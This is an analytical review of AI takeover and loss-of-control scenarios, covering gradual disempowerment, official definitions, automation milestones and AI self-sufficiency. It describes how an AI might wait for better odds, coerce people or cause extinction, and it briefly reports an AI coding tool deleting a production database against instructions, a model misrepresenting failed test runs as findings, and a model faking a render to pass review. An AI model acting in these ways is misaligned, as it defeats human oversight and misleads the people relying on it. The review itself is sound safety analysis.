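On this argument, *R* might stay at 20 until the last day and then drop to zero, rather than falling from 20 to 3 over four years. Thresholds of 50% and 80% would then give the same date, and no earlier decline would serve as a warning. In Kokotajlo's case of the locked-up AI, *R* could fall even before the final attempt if too little time remained to prepare for it.

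One objection is that people may be able to learn from smaller failures, which Kokotajlo calls "warning shots" and counts among the marks of a slow takeoff. Joe Carlsmith's point that successive AI systems may each have a somewhat better chance of taking over supports this objection. If five systems each made an attempt with a 10% chance of success, there would be a 59% chance that all five failed, which would teach people a great deal, and a 41% chance that at least one took over. A system that waited for better odds would not give people this warning.

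Yudkowsky and Soares make a convincing case about any AI that could already defeat everyone else. Whether people will see dangerous failures before they face such an AI depends on how suddenly its abilities grow and whether the rest of the world is strong enough to contain a failure.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence permanently without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or any coordinated attempt by AI to gain power. Their argument has six steps:

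1. Economies, governments and cultures now serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, for instance by voting, and partly because they depend on human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
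5. Problems in one system spread to the others, as when companies use their wealth to change the law.
6. People eventually become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and may even be unable to keep themselves alive.

The second and third steps matter most, because dependence on people is easy to overlook while it lasts. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and wages and other payments for labor have been around 60% of it for over a century. Companies make what people want because people have money, which most of them earn by working. If AI did the work, companies would have less reason to serve people.

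Governments depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to the "rentier states" that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. Human soldiers and police can also refuse orders, which limits what any ruler can do, but automated forces might not refuse. Culture has had a similar limit, because a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. AI could keep such a belief in circulation whatever happened to the people.

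Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while the share of it that people direct falls from 100% to 20%. People then direct twice as much as before, so their disempowerment is only relative. It becomes absolute if their share falls below 10%, because they then direct less than they started with. The point of no return could pass during the relative stage, when most people might feel richer than ever and see no reason to object, even as they lose the means to change course.

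Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the systems would keep one another in check. If people lost their wages, for example, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But they argue that citizens would then depend on the government for their living, while the government would no longer depend on them for taxes. The researchers also don't expect people to coordinate easily against the trend, because a company or country that insisted on keeping humans in charge could lose to one that didn't.

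Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which Davidson describes as very rough notes, disputes the conclusion that everyone would lose power. If nobody earned wages, income would go to the owners of capital, who would still be human. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition among countless copies could push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. Davidson thinks it more likely that a small number of people would become extremely powerful. He doesn't see how the few dozen people in charge of the leading countries and companies would lose control if they had truthful superintelligent advisers to warn them. He guesses that a future in which all humans are disempowered even though AI is aligned is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

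One reply is that ownership is only as secure as the government that enforces it, so people who lived on investments would also depend on the state. Another is that holding formal power is different from using it. British governments act in the king's name, but the king doesn't decide what they do. A chief executive who approved everything an AI recommended because checking would take too long might end up in a similar position.

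These replies show that a human elite could lose control, but not that it probably would. The argument is more persuasive for people outside that elite. Gradual disempowerment and Davidson's concentration of power both lead to a point of no return if "we" means most people, but only gradual disempowerment does if "we" means any humans at all.

Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. People can be selfish and incompetent, and aligned AI might give them more effective control over their circumstances. In that case, a fall in the share of decisions made by humans wouldn't by itself show that *R* was falling. *R* would depend on whether people could take the decisions back if they disliked the results.

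Because the process is slow, Davidson would leave most of the work on it until later, when people will understand it better and have more capable AI to help. This is reasonable if people's understanding grows faster than their influence shrinks. However, the people with the most reason to act would be losing the influence they need to do so, and Davidson's suggestion works only if they start before they have lost too much of it.

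Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that these scenarios depict people as hardly resisting. Kulveit and colleagues describe many feedback loops that make matters worse but none that slow the process, whereas societies usually respond to a disruptive technology with political movements, bans and conflict. Expectations alone can provoke a response, just as a rumor of bankruptcy can cause a run on a healthy bank. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that people bring about because they expect transformative AI.

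Jedlička's objection is best taken as a reason to expect *R* to jump up and down rather than fall steadily, which would make any single date for the point of no return harder to defend. It doesn't show that people would keep control. A backlash could produce restrictions that save human influence, but it could also lead to a war or an authoritarian government that ends it.

### Definitions of loss of control

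Officials seldom write about a point of no return and usually use the term "loss of control" instead. They disagree about how bad a situation has to be to qualify. The European Union's code of practice refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model." *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025) quotes the longer version of this definition, which adds possible causes such as deception and self-replication. The International AI Safety Report of 2025, which experts from many countries helped write, set a higher bar by requiring that AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control."

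Stix and colleagues illustrate this difference with an AI coding tool that wiped a company's entire production database after its user had told it not to change anything. The user couldn't reliably direct the tool, so the incident arguably meets the European definition. It doesn't meet the 2025 report's definition, because regaining control was simple.

A 2025 bill by the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defines loss of control even more broadly. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the bill's definition covers AI that behaves contrary to instructions, operates beyond its intended scope or pursues goals its designers didn't intend. The institute itself considers control lost when an operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose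 AI* (2026) uses a lower standard, that developers can't reliably predict or steer a system's behavior.

The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report changed its wording to require that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible," as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the phrase about having no clear path back and explicitly includes cases in which people passively cede control.

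| Definition | What people lose | How hard recovery must be |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, 2025 | The ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | No requirement |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | AI's compliance with instructions, rules or intended goals | No requirement |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | Anyone's control over one or more general-purpose AI systems | No clear path |
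| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Anyone's control over one or more general-purpose AI systems | Extremely costly or impossible |
| *Singapore Consensus*, 2026 | Human control of advanced AI, including by giving it up passively | No clear path |
| Institute for Security and Technology | The operator's ability to prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes | The operator can't do it |
| *Assessing the Empirical Evidence*, 2026 | Developers' ability to reliably predict or steer a system | No requirement |

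Loss of control in the 2026 report comes close to a point of no return only where the report uses the word "impossible", and the two ideas still differ. Loss of control concerns particular AI systems. A system might permanently escape its developers but be too weak to threaten anyone, and people would then keep most of their ability to reduce the wider risk. The point of no return could also pass while every existing AI followed its instructions, as in Kokotajlo's example of an economy too dependent on AI to slow down.

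Gradual disempowerment is closest to what the International AI Safety Report calls passive loss of control, in which people hand important decisions to AI because of competitive pressure or strong trust in its judgment. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption can also make people lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, nobody would be in control if AI systems made financial markets and supply chains too erratic for any government to manage.

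Several researchers have replaced the single threshold with degrees of loss of control. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) observes that earlier writing treated control as something people either have or lack, and that a chatbot getting around one of its own restrictions is technically a loss of control. On the Institute for Security and Technology's scale of warning levels, level 0 means there are no signs of loss of control, level 1 means they appear only in research, and level 4 means incidents are widespread and cause measurable harm. At level 5, control has fundamentally failed and corrective measures don't work. Below level 5, the levels mostly measure how much evidence of bad behavior exists, which may be a poor guide to how much people could still do about it.

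Stix and colleagues grade events by severity, meaning how many people they harm and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. This gives three categories:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe and permanent as possible, with human extinction as the example.

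The categories are based on a review of 130 works, which found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage, and four of those ended in extinction. The boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion in economic damage, adapted from a US government threshold for national emergencies.

The weakness of this method is that it uses one dollar figure for both severity and persistence. Each scenario therefore scores equally on both, and the graph has no place for an outcome that is mild but permanent, as relative disempowerment could be. Stix and colleagues describe the upper limit of their scale as humanity losing control of its future in an absolute sense, which would seem to include relative disempowerment, but they leave human disempowerment out of their study because it is so uncertain.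 *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* does allow for such an outcome, noting that a permanent loss of control need not lead to extinction or even catastrophe. People could live comfortably for centuries after the point of no return without any say in what happened to them.

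## Full automation of cognitive labor

Gradual disempowerment begins when AI takes over work that gives people influence. For mental work, the process would end in full automation. Forecasters often put a date on this endpoint, but the date means little unless they say whether AI will be able to do all mental work by then or will actually be doing it.

Suppose that by 2035 an AI can handle everything tax advisers do, but the law still requires a human signature and most clients still want to talk to a person. People could then go on doing most of the work, possibly forever, even though AI was able to do all of it.

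### The definitions in use

Tom Davidson's 2023 study defines its endpoint by capability, as AI that could readily perform 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, whether as one system or as many working together. Davidson weights tasks by their economic value in 2022. This keeps the list fixed, so the endpoint doesn't move when people find new mental work to replace what machines have taken over. Davidson suggests that people may already have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people worked on farms, yet they still have plenty of cognitive work to do.

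OpenAI's charter sets a lower bar for AGI, which is to outperform people at "most economically valuable work." If mental tasks made up 70% of the value of all work, an AI that could do three-quarters of them would cover 52.5% of the total, which counts as "most," while a quarter of cognitive labor still needed people. At the launch of the company's GPT-6 Astra model in 2026, OpenAI's Greg Brockman said that AGI was here, according to the newsletter Latent Space. Even if that were true under the charter's definition, full automation could still be years away.

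*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) counts an AI as AGI if it is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. Mollick acknowledges that this leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. Even so, Mollick judged that Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, only "almost" met this definition.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses a milestone called "Automated Coder", which is based on a company's preference instead of a list of tasks. An AI company reaches it when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's model, the AI coders must also need no more than 5% of the company's computing power.

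For cognitive work in general, AI Futures Project has a milestone called TED-AI, its strict version of AGI. As in the group's test for superintelligence, the AI must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, but only at the level of a human expert. It only has to be able to do any given tenth of those jobs at once, using half of the country's AI computing power, so doing all of them might take about five times as much computing power as the country has. If chips are scarce, AI could be able to do any one of these jobs years before it can do all of them at the same time.

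*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) applies the term only to AI research and development, which it calls fully automated when AI systems drive the entire process.

A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers used two milestones, which AI Futures Project gives as "unaided machines outperforming humans in every possible task" and "all human occupations becoming fully automatable."

| Definition | Work it covers | How much of it | Can do or does |
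|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Cognitive tasks, weighted by 2022 value | 100% | Can do |
| OpenAI's charter | All economically valuable work | Most | Can do |
| 2023 survey, tasks | Every possible task | 100% | Can do |
| 2023 survey, occupations | Every human occupation | 100% | Can do |
| AI Futures Project, Automated Coder | Coding at an AI company | Enough that the company would sooner lose its engineers than its AI | Can do |
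| AI Futures Project, TED-AI | Remote jobs in the United States | 95% | Can do |
| Toner and colleagues | AI research and development | The entire process | Does |

Almost all of these definitions concern what AI can do, so a forecast based on one of them is not a prediction of when office jobs will disappear.

### Two survey answers 69 years apart

The researchers' median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047. Their median for all occupations becoming automatable was 2116.

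These answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that beat people at every possible task could do every task in every occupation. The occupations milestone should therefore arrive no later than the tasks milestone, but its median forecast is 69 years later.

The word "task" may have made researchers think of something self-contained, such as translating a page, and "occupation" of a surgeon or a head teacher, who has to answer to patients or parents. Davidson points out that the tasks in a job are connected in messy ways and that employers have set everything up for one person who knows the full context. This is a good reason to expect whole jobs to be harder to automate than isolated tasks, but the two medians are still inconsistent, because keeping track of the context is also a task and the first milestone covers every possible task.

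Researchers also gave very different forecasts depending on whether they were asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year in which it would reach a given probability. The AI Futures Project concludes that most experts don't seem to have thought much about when AGI will arrive. Both milestones include physical work, so neither median is a forecast for cognitive labor alone. The survey is now three years old, and it is better evidence of how forecasters respond to wording than of when AI will reach any particular capability.

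### How much output would be lost without people

In 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra proposed measuring automation by how much a sector's output would fall if people could no longer do any of its work. This avoids having to decide what counts as a task. So far, output in every major sector would have fallen by 100%. Farmers have far better machines than they had in the year 1000, but without farmers the tractors would stand still and everyone would starve.

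Cotra names three milestones:

- **Adequacy** is the first time the loss is below 100%, because machines can produce at least something by themselves.
- **Parity** is the first time a sector would lose more by removing the AI than by removing the people.
- **Supremacy** is the first time a sector would produce more without people than with them.

The relationship between them is easier to see with three quantities. Let *B* be a sector's output with both people and AI, *H* its output with people alone, and *A* its output with AI alone. Then

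loss without people = 1 − *A*/*B*

loss without AI = 1 − *H*/*B*

Adequacy means that *A* is above zero. Parity means that *A* is greater than *H*, because the loss without AI is then the larger of the two. Supremacy means that *A* is greater than *B*.

The next table follows an imaginary tax-preparation industry through all three milestones. Output is in millions of tax returns a year, and people alone can always prepare 100 million.

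| Stage | People and AI (*B*) | People alone (*H*) | AI alone (*A*) | Loss without people | Loss without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 120 | 100 | 0 | 100% | 17% |
| Adequacy | 150 | 100 | 3 | 98% | 33% |
| Parity | 250 | 100 | 105 | 58% | 60% |
| Cotra's 25% threshold | 400 | 100 | 300 | 25% | 75% |
| Supremacy | 1,000 | 100 | 1,050 | 5% gain | 90% |

At parity, the industry would still lose 58% of its output without its human staff, so parity is no general reason to dismiss them. The losses from removing the people and from removing the machines can add up to more than 100%, because each makes the other more productive. Cotra estimates that farm yields would fall by well over 90% without machines and by 100% without people.

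AI has already passed supremacy in chess. A person working with a chess program can do no better than accept every move it suggests, and paying for that person's time only reduces the number of games the team can win per dollar.

The 25% threshold comes from Cotra's earlier definition of full automation of AI research. The leading AI company meets it if firing all its technical staff would slow its technical progress by less than 25%. Cotra calls the figure arbitrary and places it somewhat beyond parity. It lies beyond parity only if removing the AI would slow progress by more than 25%, which seems safe to assume when the AI can do three-quarters of the research alone. But "full" overstates the automation at this stage, because people in the table still raise output from 300 million returns to 400 million, an increase of a third.

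On this scale, the Automated Coder milestone is Cotra's parity applied to coding. Wages aside, a company would rather lose its engineers than its AI when the AI alone would produce more than the engineers alone. A company could reach this point while its engineers were more productive than ever.

### Measuring a sector without its people

Nobody is likely to measure *A* directly, because no company will stop all its researchers from working just to run the test. Cotra thinks that today's AI agents would probably get hopelessly stuck within weeks if they replaced every AI researcher, but she would not be completely shocked to learn that AI research had already reached adequacy. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) similarly asks how anyone will know when a company has reached Automated Coder.

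Forecasters can more easily estimate *B*/*H*, which is how much AI speeds people up. In a later 2026 update, AI Futures Project uses this speedup to predict when Automated Coder will arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are that AI currently makes coding at AI companies twice as fast, that the gain over unaided work (the speedup minus one) doubles every five months, and that Automated Coder corresponds to a twentyfold speedup. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

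The starting speedup is very uncertain. In an internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026, staff estimated it at about four times on average, which would shorten the wait to about 13 months. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04 times, from a study by the AI evaluation group METR, would lengthen the wait to almost four years.

The reasoning also has a gap, because a large speedup doesn't prove that AI could do the work alone. The same LessWrong commenter asks whether AI might make development 10 or 100 times faster before companies can lay off their engineers, which is possible. If AI did 95% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 5% at their usual speed, the whole job would go 20 times faster but would still stop without them. Farm machinery has similarly sped up farming without removing the need for farmers. A twentyfold speedup makes Automated Coder more likely, since little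 human work is left to replace, but the last 5% may be the hardest part.

### What AI could do in late 2026

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tests models on its own employees' work, including designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that Epoch gave six models 11 realistic tasks in the October round, and they answer "not yet" to the question of whether AI can automate Epoch.

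Epoch's staff grade each AI result against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these requirements on average. They stress that a score of 65% means failing the task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

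In the November round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again found that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. On a task analyzing a data center, two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would be a serious problem for a company that wanted AI to check its own results.

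The result that no model passed any task depends partly on how Epoch chooses the tasks. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates chart-making in its daily work. If it keeps removing tasks that AI can do, models could keep failing every task in the test even as AI takes over more of the organization's work.

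The Remote Labor Index instead tests AI on freelance work. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it contains 240 real projects from 23 fields, which are worth more than $140,000 and represent over 6,000 hours of professional work. That averages about 25 hours and nearly $600 per project. Human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

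When the index came out in 2025, the best AI agent had a rate of 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives July 2026 rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The researchers capped spending on Fable 5 at $150 per project, about a quarter of the average human price, so AI is already much cheaper on the projects it can do. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so 15.8% probably understates what the best models can do.

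The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with an AI judge, which accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with the 6.3% that people had accepted. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a realistic view of a bathroom, but the actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI is still weak at using that kind of software.

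An 82% score at Epoch is compatible with a 15.8% automation rate because the two measure different things. Suppose a project has ten requirements and an AI has the same independent chance of meeting each one. At 65% per requirement, it would meet all ten about 1% of the time; at 82%, about 14% of the time. Clients usually pay for finished work, so steady progress on the parts of a job can have little economic effect for years and then suddenly a large one. Hong and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why AI has affected the economy less than one would expect from its test scores.

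These tests measure what AI can do under controlled conditions. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, examined how people actually use it. The study found that demand for freelance services was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. OpenAI benefits from a finding that AI creates work, but one would also expect this finding at the current stage of Cotra's scale, because people who use AI can produce much more than AI can alone before parity and for some time after it.

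### Why adoption could take decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but over decades. They call this view "AI as normal technology." Narayanan presented it to AI researchers in a July 2026 talk, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026).

On this account, a technology affects the economy in four stages. Researchers develop new capabilities, companies turn them into products, people begin to use the products, and organizations then restructure around them. The last stage is the slowest. Factory owners, for example, gained little from replacing a central steam engine with an electric generator. They gained much more when they rearranged whole factories around power they could send anywhere, which took 40 years to work out. Narayanan thinks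 organizations have hardly begun to restructure around AI, even in software engineering.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide software work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that someone can take responsibility for. Writing the code was perhaps a third of the work. If AI made it instantaneous and changed nothing else, engineers would be only 1.5 times as productive. If AI made coding four times as fast, the speedup Anthropic's staff estimate, they would be 1.33 times as productive. Narayanan adds that the work of deciding and delivering may even be increasing as coding takes less time.

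Employers also need AI to be reliable. If an agent that is right 70% of the time always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks, a company can safely hand those tasks over, but if it has a 30% chance of failing at any task, somebody has to check everything. Narayanan's team found that over roughly two years, leading models became far more accurate but their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

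Narayanan also cites evidence from employment. A decade ago the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would be basically extinct within five years, but their numbers have grown. The number of human translators has stayed roughly stable, although machine translation was nearly as good as human translation almost ten years ago. These cases count against predictions of sudden unemployment. They are weaker evidence about what AI can do, because cheaper work often increases demand, and people can keep their jobs even in a sector where AI could do most of the work.

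Davidson reached a similar view of adoption by different reasoning. In 2023 Davidson guessed that it would take about three years to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. Davidson expected actual use to grow more slowly, taking about ten years to rise from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%, provided the AI was aligned, because workers would try to block adoption and people would hesitate to let machines make nearly all decisions even with good evidence that it was safe.

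The comparison with electricity has an important limit, because electric motors couldn't redesign a factory. The pace of change depended on how quickly people learned to do it. In Cotra's terms, the loss from removing people stayed at 100%. An AI well past adequacy could plan the reorganization itself, or run a new company that never had human staff. Narayanan allows for this, saying that the framework holds unless something such as recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern.

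### Why AI companies may automate themselves first

AI companies face fewer of these obstacles than other employers. Toner and colleagues, drawing on a workshop held in July 2025, point out that researchers at these companies know their own models' strengths and weaknesses and can choose tasks accordingly. The people building the models also know AI research better than any other work, so they develop and test new models on it. Competition pushes each company to automate as fast as it can. One workshop participant described using internal AI tools to create about a thousand environments for training future models, far more than a person could have made alone.

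An AI company can use a new model in its own research before the public knows the model exists, while most other industries have to wait for a product and sometimes for a regulator's approval. Davidson adds that a company might prefer to use its computing power to improve its AI rather than to serve customers, and then deploy a much better system all at once.

Some experts at the workshop expected rapid progress toward highly automated research, while others expected progress to slow and level off much earlier. Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not settle the dispute, because the two sides would interpret it using different assumptions about how AI research works.

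Narayanan accepts that a company might achieve recursive self-improvement but denies that this would put everyone out of work. Developing a medical treatment would still involve clinical trials with thousands of patients over 10 to 15 years. Narayanan also expects AI to improve fastest at tasks with easily checked answers, and thinks it is a long way from matching human creativity. AI's recent successes in mathematics, including its proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, make the claim about creativity harder to defend. They are consistent with the prediction about easily checked tasks, because formal proofs are among the easiest things to check.

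Both sides could be right about different parts of the economy. A company might automate nearly all its research by 2030 while hospitals, courts and schools took until 2050 to change. Narayanan's slow timetable would then matter more to workers, but it would do little to reassure a rival government, because the company's AI could become dangerous before hospitals had changed. Toner and colleagues describe a case in which AI research speeds up enormously in secret, and outsiders see few effects until the resulting systems suddenly start operating in the world.

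### Forecasts for 2030 and 2040

In late 2026, two well-informed commentators gave dates ten years apart. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had earlier thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

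The table lists these dates alongside others from 2026. Cotra's date is approximate because it comes from adding several estimates of "a couple of years" or less.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Cotra | Supremacy in AI research | About 2031 |
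| METR | 99% automation of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 |

Much of the spread comes from the choice of milestone. Planned Obsolescence notes that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing its definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. At the end of 2026, Patel's date was a little over three years away and Erdil's a little over thirteen, about four times as far. Patel's milestone is a level of ability, while "full automation" can include the time it takes to put AI to work. They therefore disagree less than their dates suggest, but they probably disagree about more than definitions, since Erdil thinks a rapid explosion in the next few years is unlikely.

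Forecasts of the same milestone are also unstable. Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes the model behind those forecasts for having 33 parameters, compared with 8 in its own. Changing just one of the 33, which governs whether progress on longer tasks accelerates, could move the date of Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

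AI Futures Project has since clarified that its dates assume AI is developed as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it. Erdil's 2040 and the group's dates could therefore both be correct if governments or companies slowed AI development.

### A capability or a consequence

Most forecasters define full automation of cognitive labor by AI's capabilities, so AI could reach this endpoint without anyone outside the company that developed it losing a job.

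Cotra's scale is closer to a consequence, because the loss of output depends on the sector as well as the AI. A law firm that has always relied on conversations between partners might collapse if the partners left, while a new firm that had written everything down for its AI might lose only a tenth of its output. The same model could therefore be below parity in the old firm and beyond it in the new one. The test is still hypothetical, because it is based on what would happen if people left, and they may never do so.

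Only the "does" version is defined entirely by consequences, and it is hard to use as the end of a takeoff. A country could require human judges and elected officials forever, so AI might never do all mental work, however capable it became. Narayanan regards AI that owns companies and hires and fires people as a catastrophe for human dignity and democracy, even if the AI is aligned, and wants governments to prevent it. If they succeeded, some mental work would stay with humans and AI would never reach this endpoint.

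The two versions also involve different dangers. The sudden takeover that Davidson worries about requires only that AI can do the work, whether or not anyone uses it, while gradual disempowerment depends on what AI actually does. A government that watched only employment figures might notice the gradual loss of influence but miss the risk of a sudden takeover.

An AI that did every office job in the world would still depend on people to repair power lines, mine copper and build chips, unless machines had taken over that work too.

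## AI that could sustain itself without humans

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra proposed an endpoint that includes this physical work. Under her definition, a population of AI systems is self-sufficient if it has the chips, power plants, factories and robots to keep making copies of itself even if every human suddenly died. It must be able to continue until growth reaches hard physical limits, such as the number of AI systems the Earth can support.

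The ability in this definition depends on equipment as well as skill. An AI might know exactly how to run a power plant and still not qualify, because people had never given it the robots to do so. Yamakawa (2024) similarly argues that maintaining oneself in the physical world is fundamentally different from being intelligent.

Cotra considers it an advantage that the definition depends on equipment. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their work as soon as AI can do it, and doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. Anyone who expects a much longer delay disagrees with her about how AI will develop, and she thinks that disagreement is more worth arguing about than the meaning of "AGI."

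### What the AI would have to do

Cotra's requirements become harder the longer the AI has to last:

- To avoid shutting down, it has to maintain, repair and eventually replace its power supply, its buildings and its chips.
- To multiply, it can at first make its software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. After that it has to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centers and power plants.
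- To keep multiplying, it has to find substitutes for whatever runs short, cope with the heat and pollution from its own industry, and survive rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

An online atlas by Globaia gives an idea of how much AI would have to do to sustain itself without humans. It divides AI's physical supply chain into 109 stages linked by 213 dependencies. At 32 of the stages, a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply.

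The AI could build some of the robots and factories it needed after people died, but it would have to finish before its existing equipment wore out. According to the research group AI Impacts, the processors that run AI last about five to seven years, and the power grid would probably fail much sooner without its staff.

### The link to human extinction

Cotra, who studies whether AI could take over the world, chose this endpoint because it bears directly on the worst form of takeover, in which AI kills everyone. An AI that did this before it could sustain itself would also destroy itself.

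AI Impacts makes the same argument and responds to the objection that a very capable AI could learn to run everything once people were gone. Such an AI would be risking its future on untested skills. If it tested them first, people would probably notice, since it is much easier to detect an AI making its own chips than one lying about its goals. This second point is weaker if Cotra is right about the industry, because companies that automated their factories for profit would be testing the AI's skills openly, without anyone finding it suspicious.

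The argument gives an AI a reason not to kill everyone, but only if the AI has long-term goals and judges its own abilities correctly. An AI that didn't care about surviving could still cause extinction, as could one that overestimated what its robots could do.

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of RAND gives a different reason why an AI would need to manage without people: a first attack meant to cause extinction would leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would spare more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. Vermeer's team examined how AI might cause extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or climate change. He reports that, besides being able to carry on without human support, the AI would need the aim of causing extinction, control of the physical systems that could do it, and the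 ability to get people to help and to hide what it was doing.

Vermeer's requirement is easier to meet than Cotra's. The AI would only have to keep working until the last survivors died, which it might manage with stored fuel and spare parts. It would therefore not need to be self-sufficient to cause human extinction unless it intended to outlive humanity.

### Why it is a late marker

An AI could take control of the world long before it could sustain itself without people. Cotra notes that it might manipulate or coerce people into building what it needed, perhaps in secret. She adds that it might rule securely while people still did key physical jobs.

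People might also find it hard to use the power that this dependence gives them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organization can have the legal authority and physical access to switch off an AI and still be unable to do so, because it has no other way to run its hospitals, banks or communications. Power-plant workers could stop the AI, but this would also stop every service that relied on it.

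Cotra therefore warns against waiting for self-sufficient AI before taking precautions. She finds the idea useful before such AI exists because a misaligned AI that wanted to take over would probably try to become less dependent on people, and people could watch for signs of that.

### Two forecasts

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years, and more likely than not will exist within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10% or 20%.

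In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and Lee agree that today's humanoid robots aren't very useful. Cotra suspects that the main problem is their "brains," as it was with self-driving cars. Lee thinks their bodies, especially their hands, are a long way from good enough. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. Clara Collier, the moderator, mentioned an argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that engineers can't collect the data to train a robot's touch because they don't yet have sensors that could record what human touch detects.

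Surgical robots provide some support for Cotra's view. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes one that, controlled by a person, can peel a quail egg without damaging the membrane inside. Machines can evidently make very delicate movements under skilled control, but this doesn't show that a cheap robot could do the same while walking around a mine. A better test would be to have people operate humanoid robots remotely, since anything the robots still couldn't do would mostly be due to the limits of their bodies.

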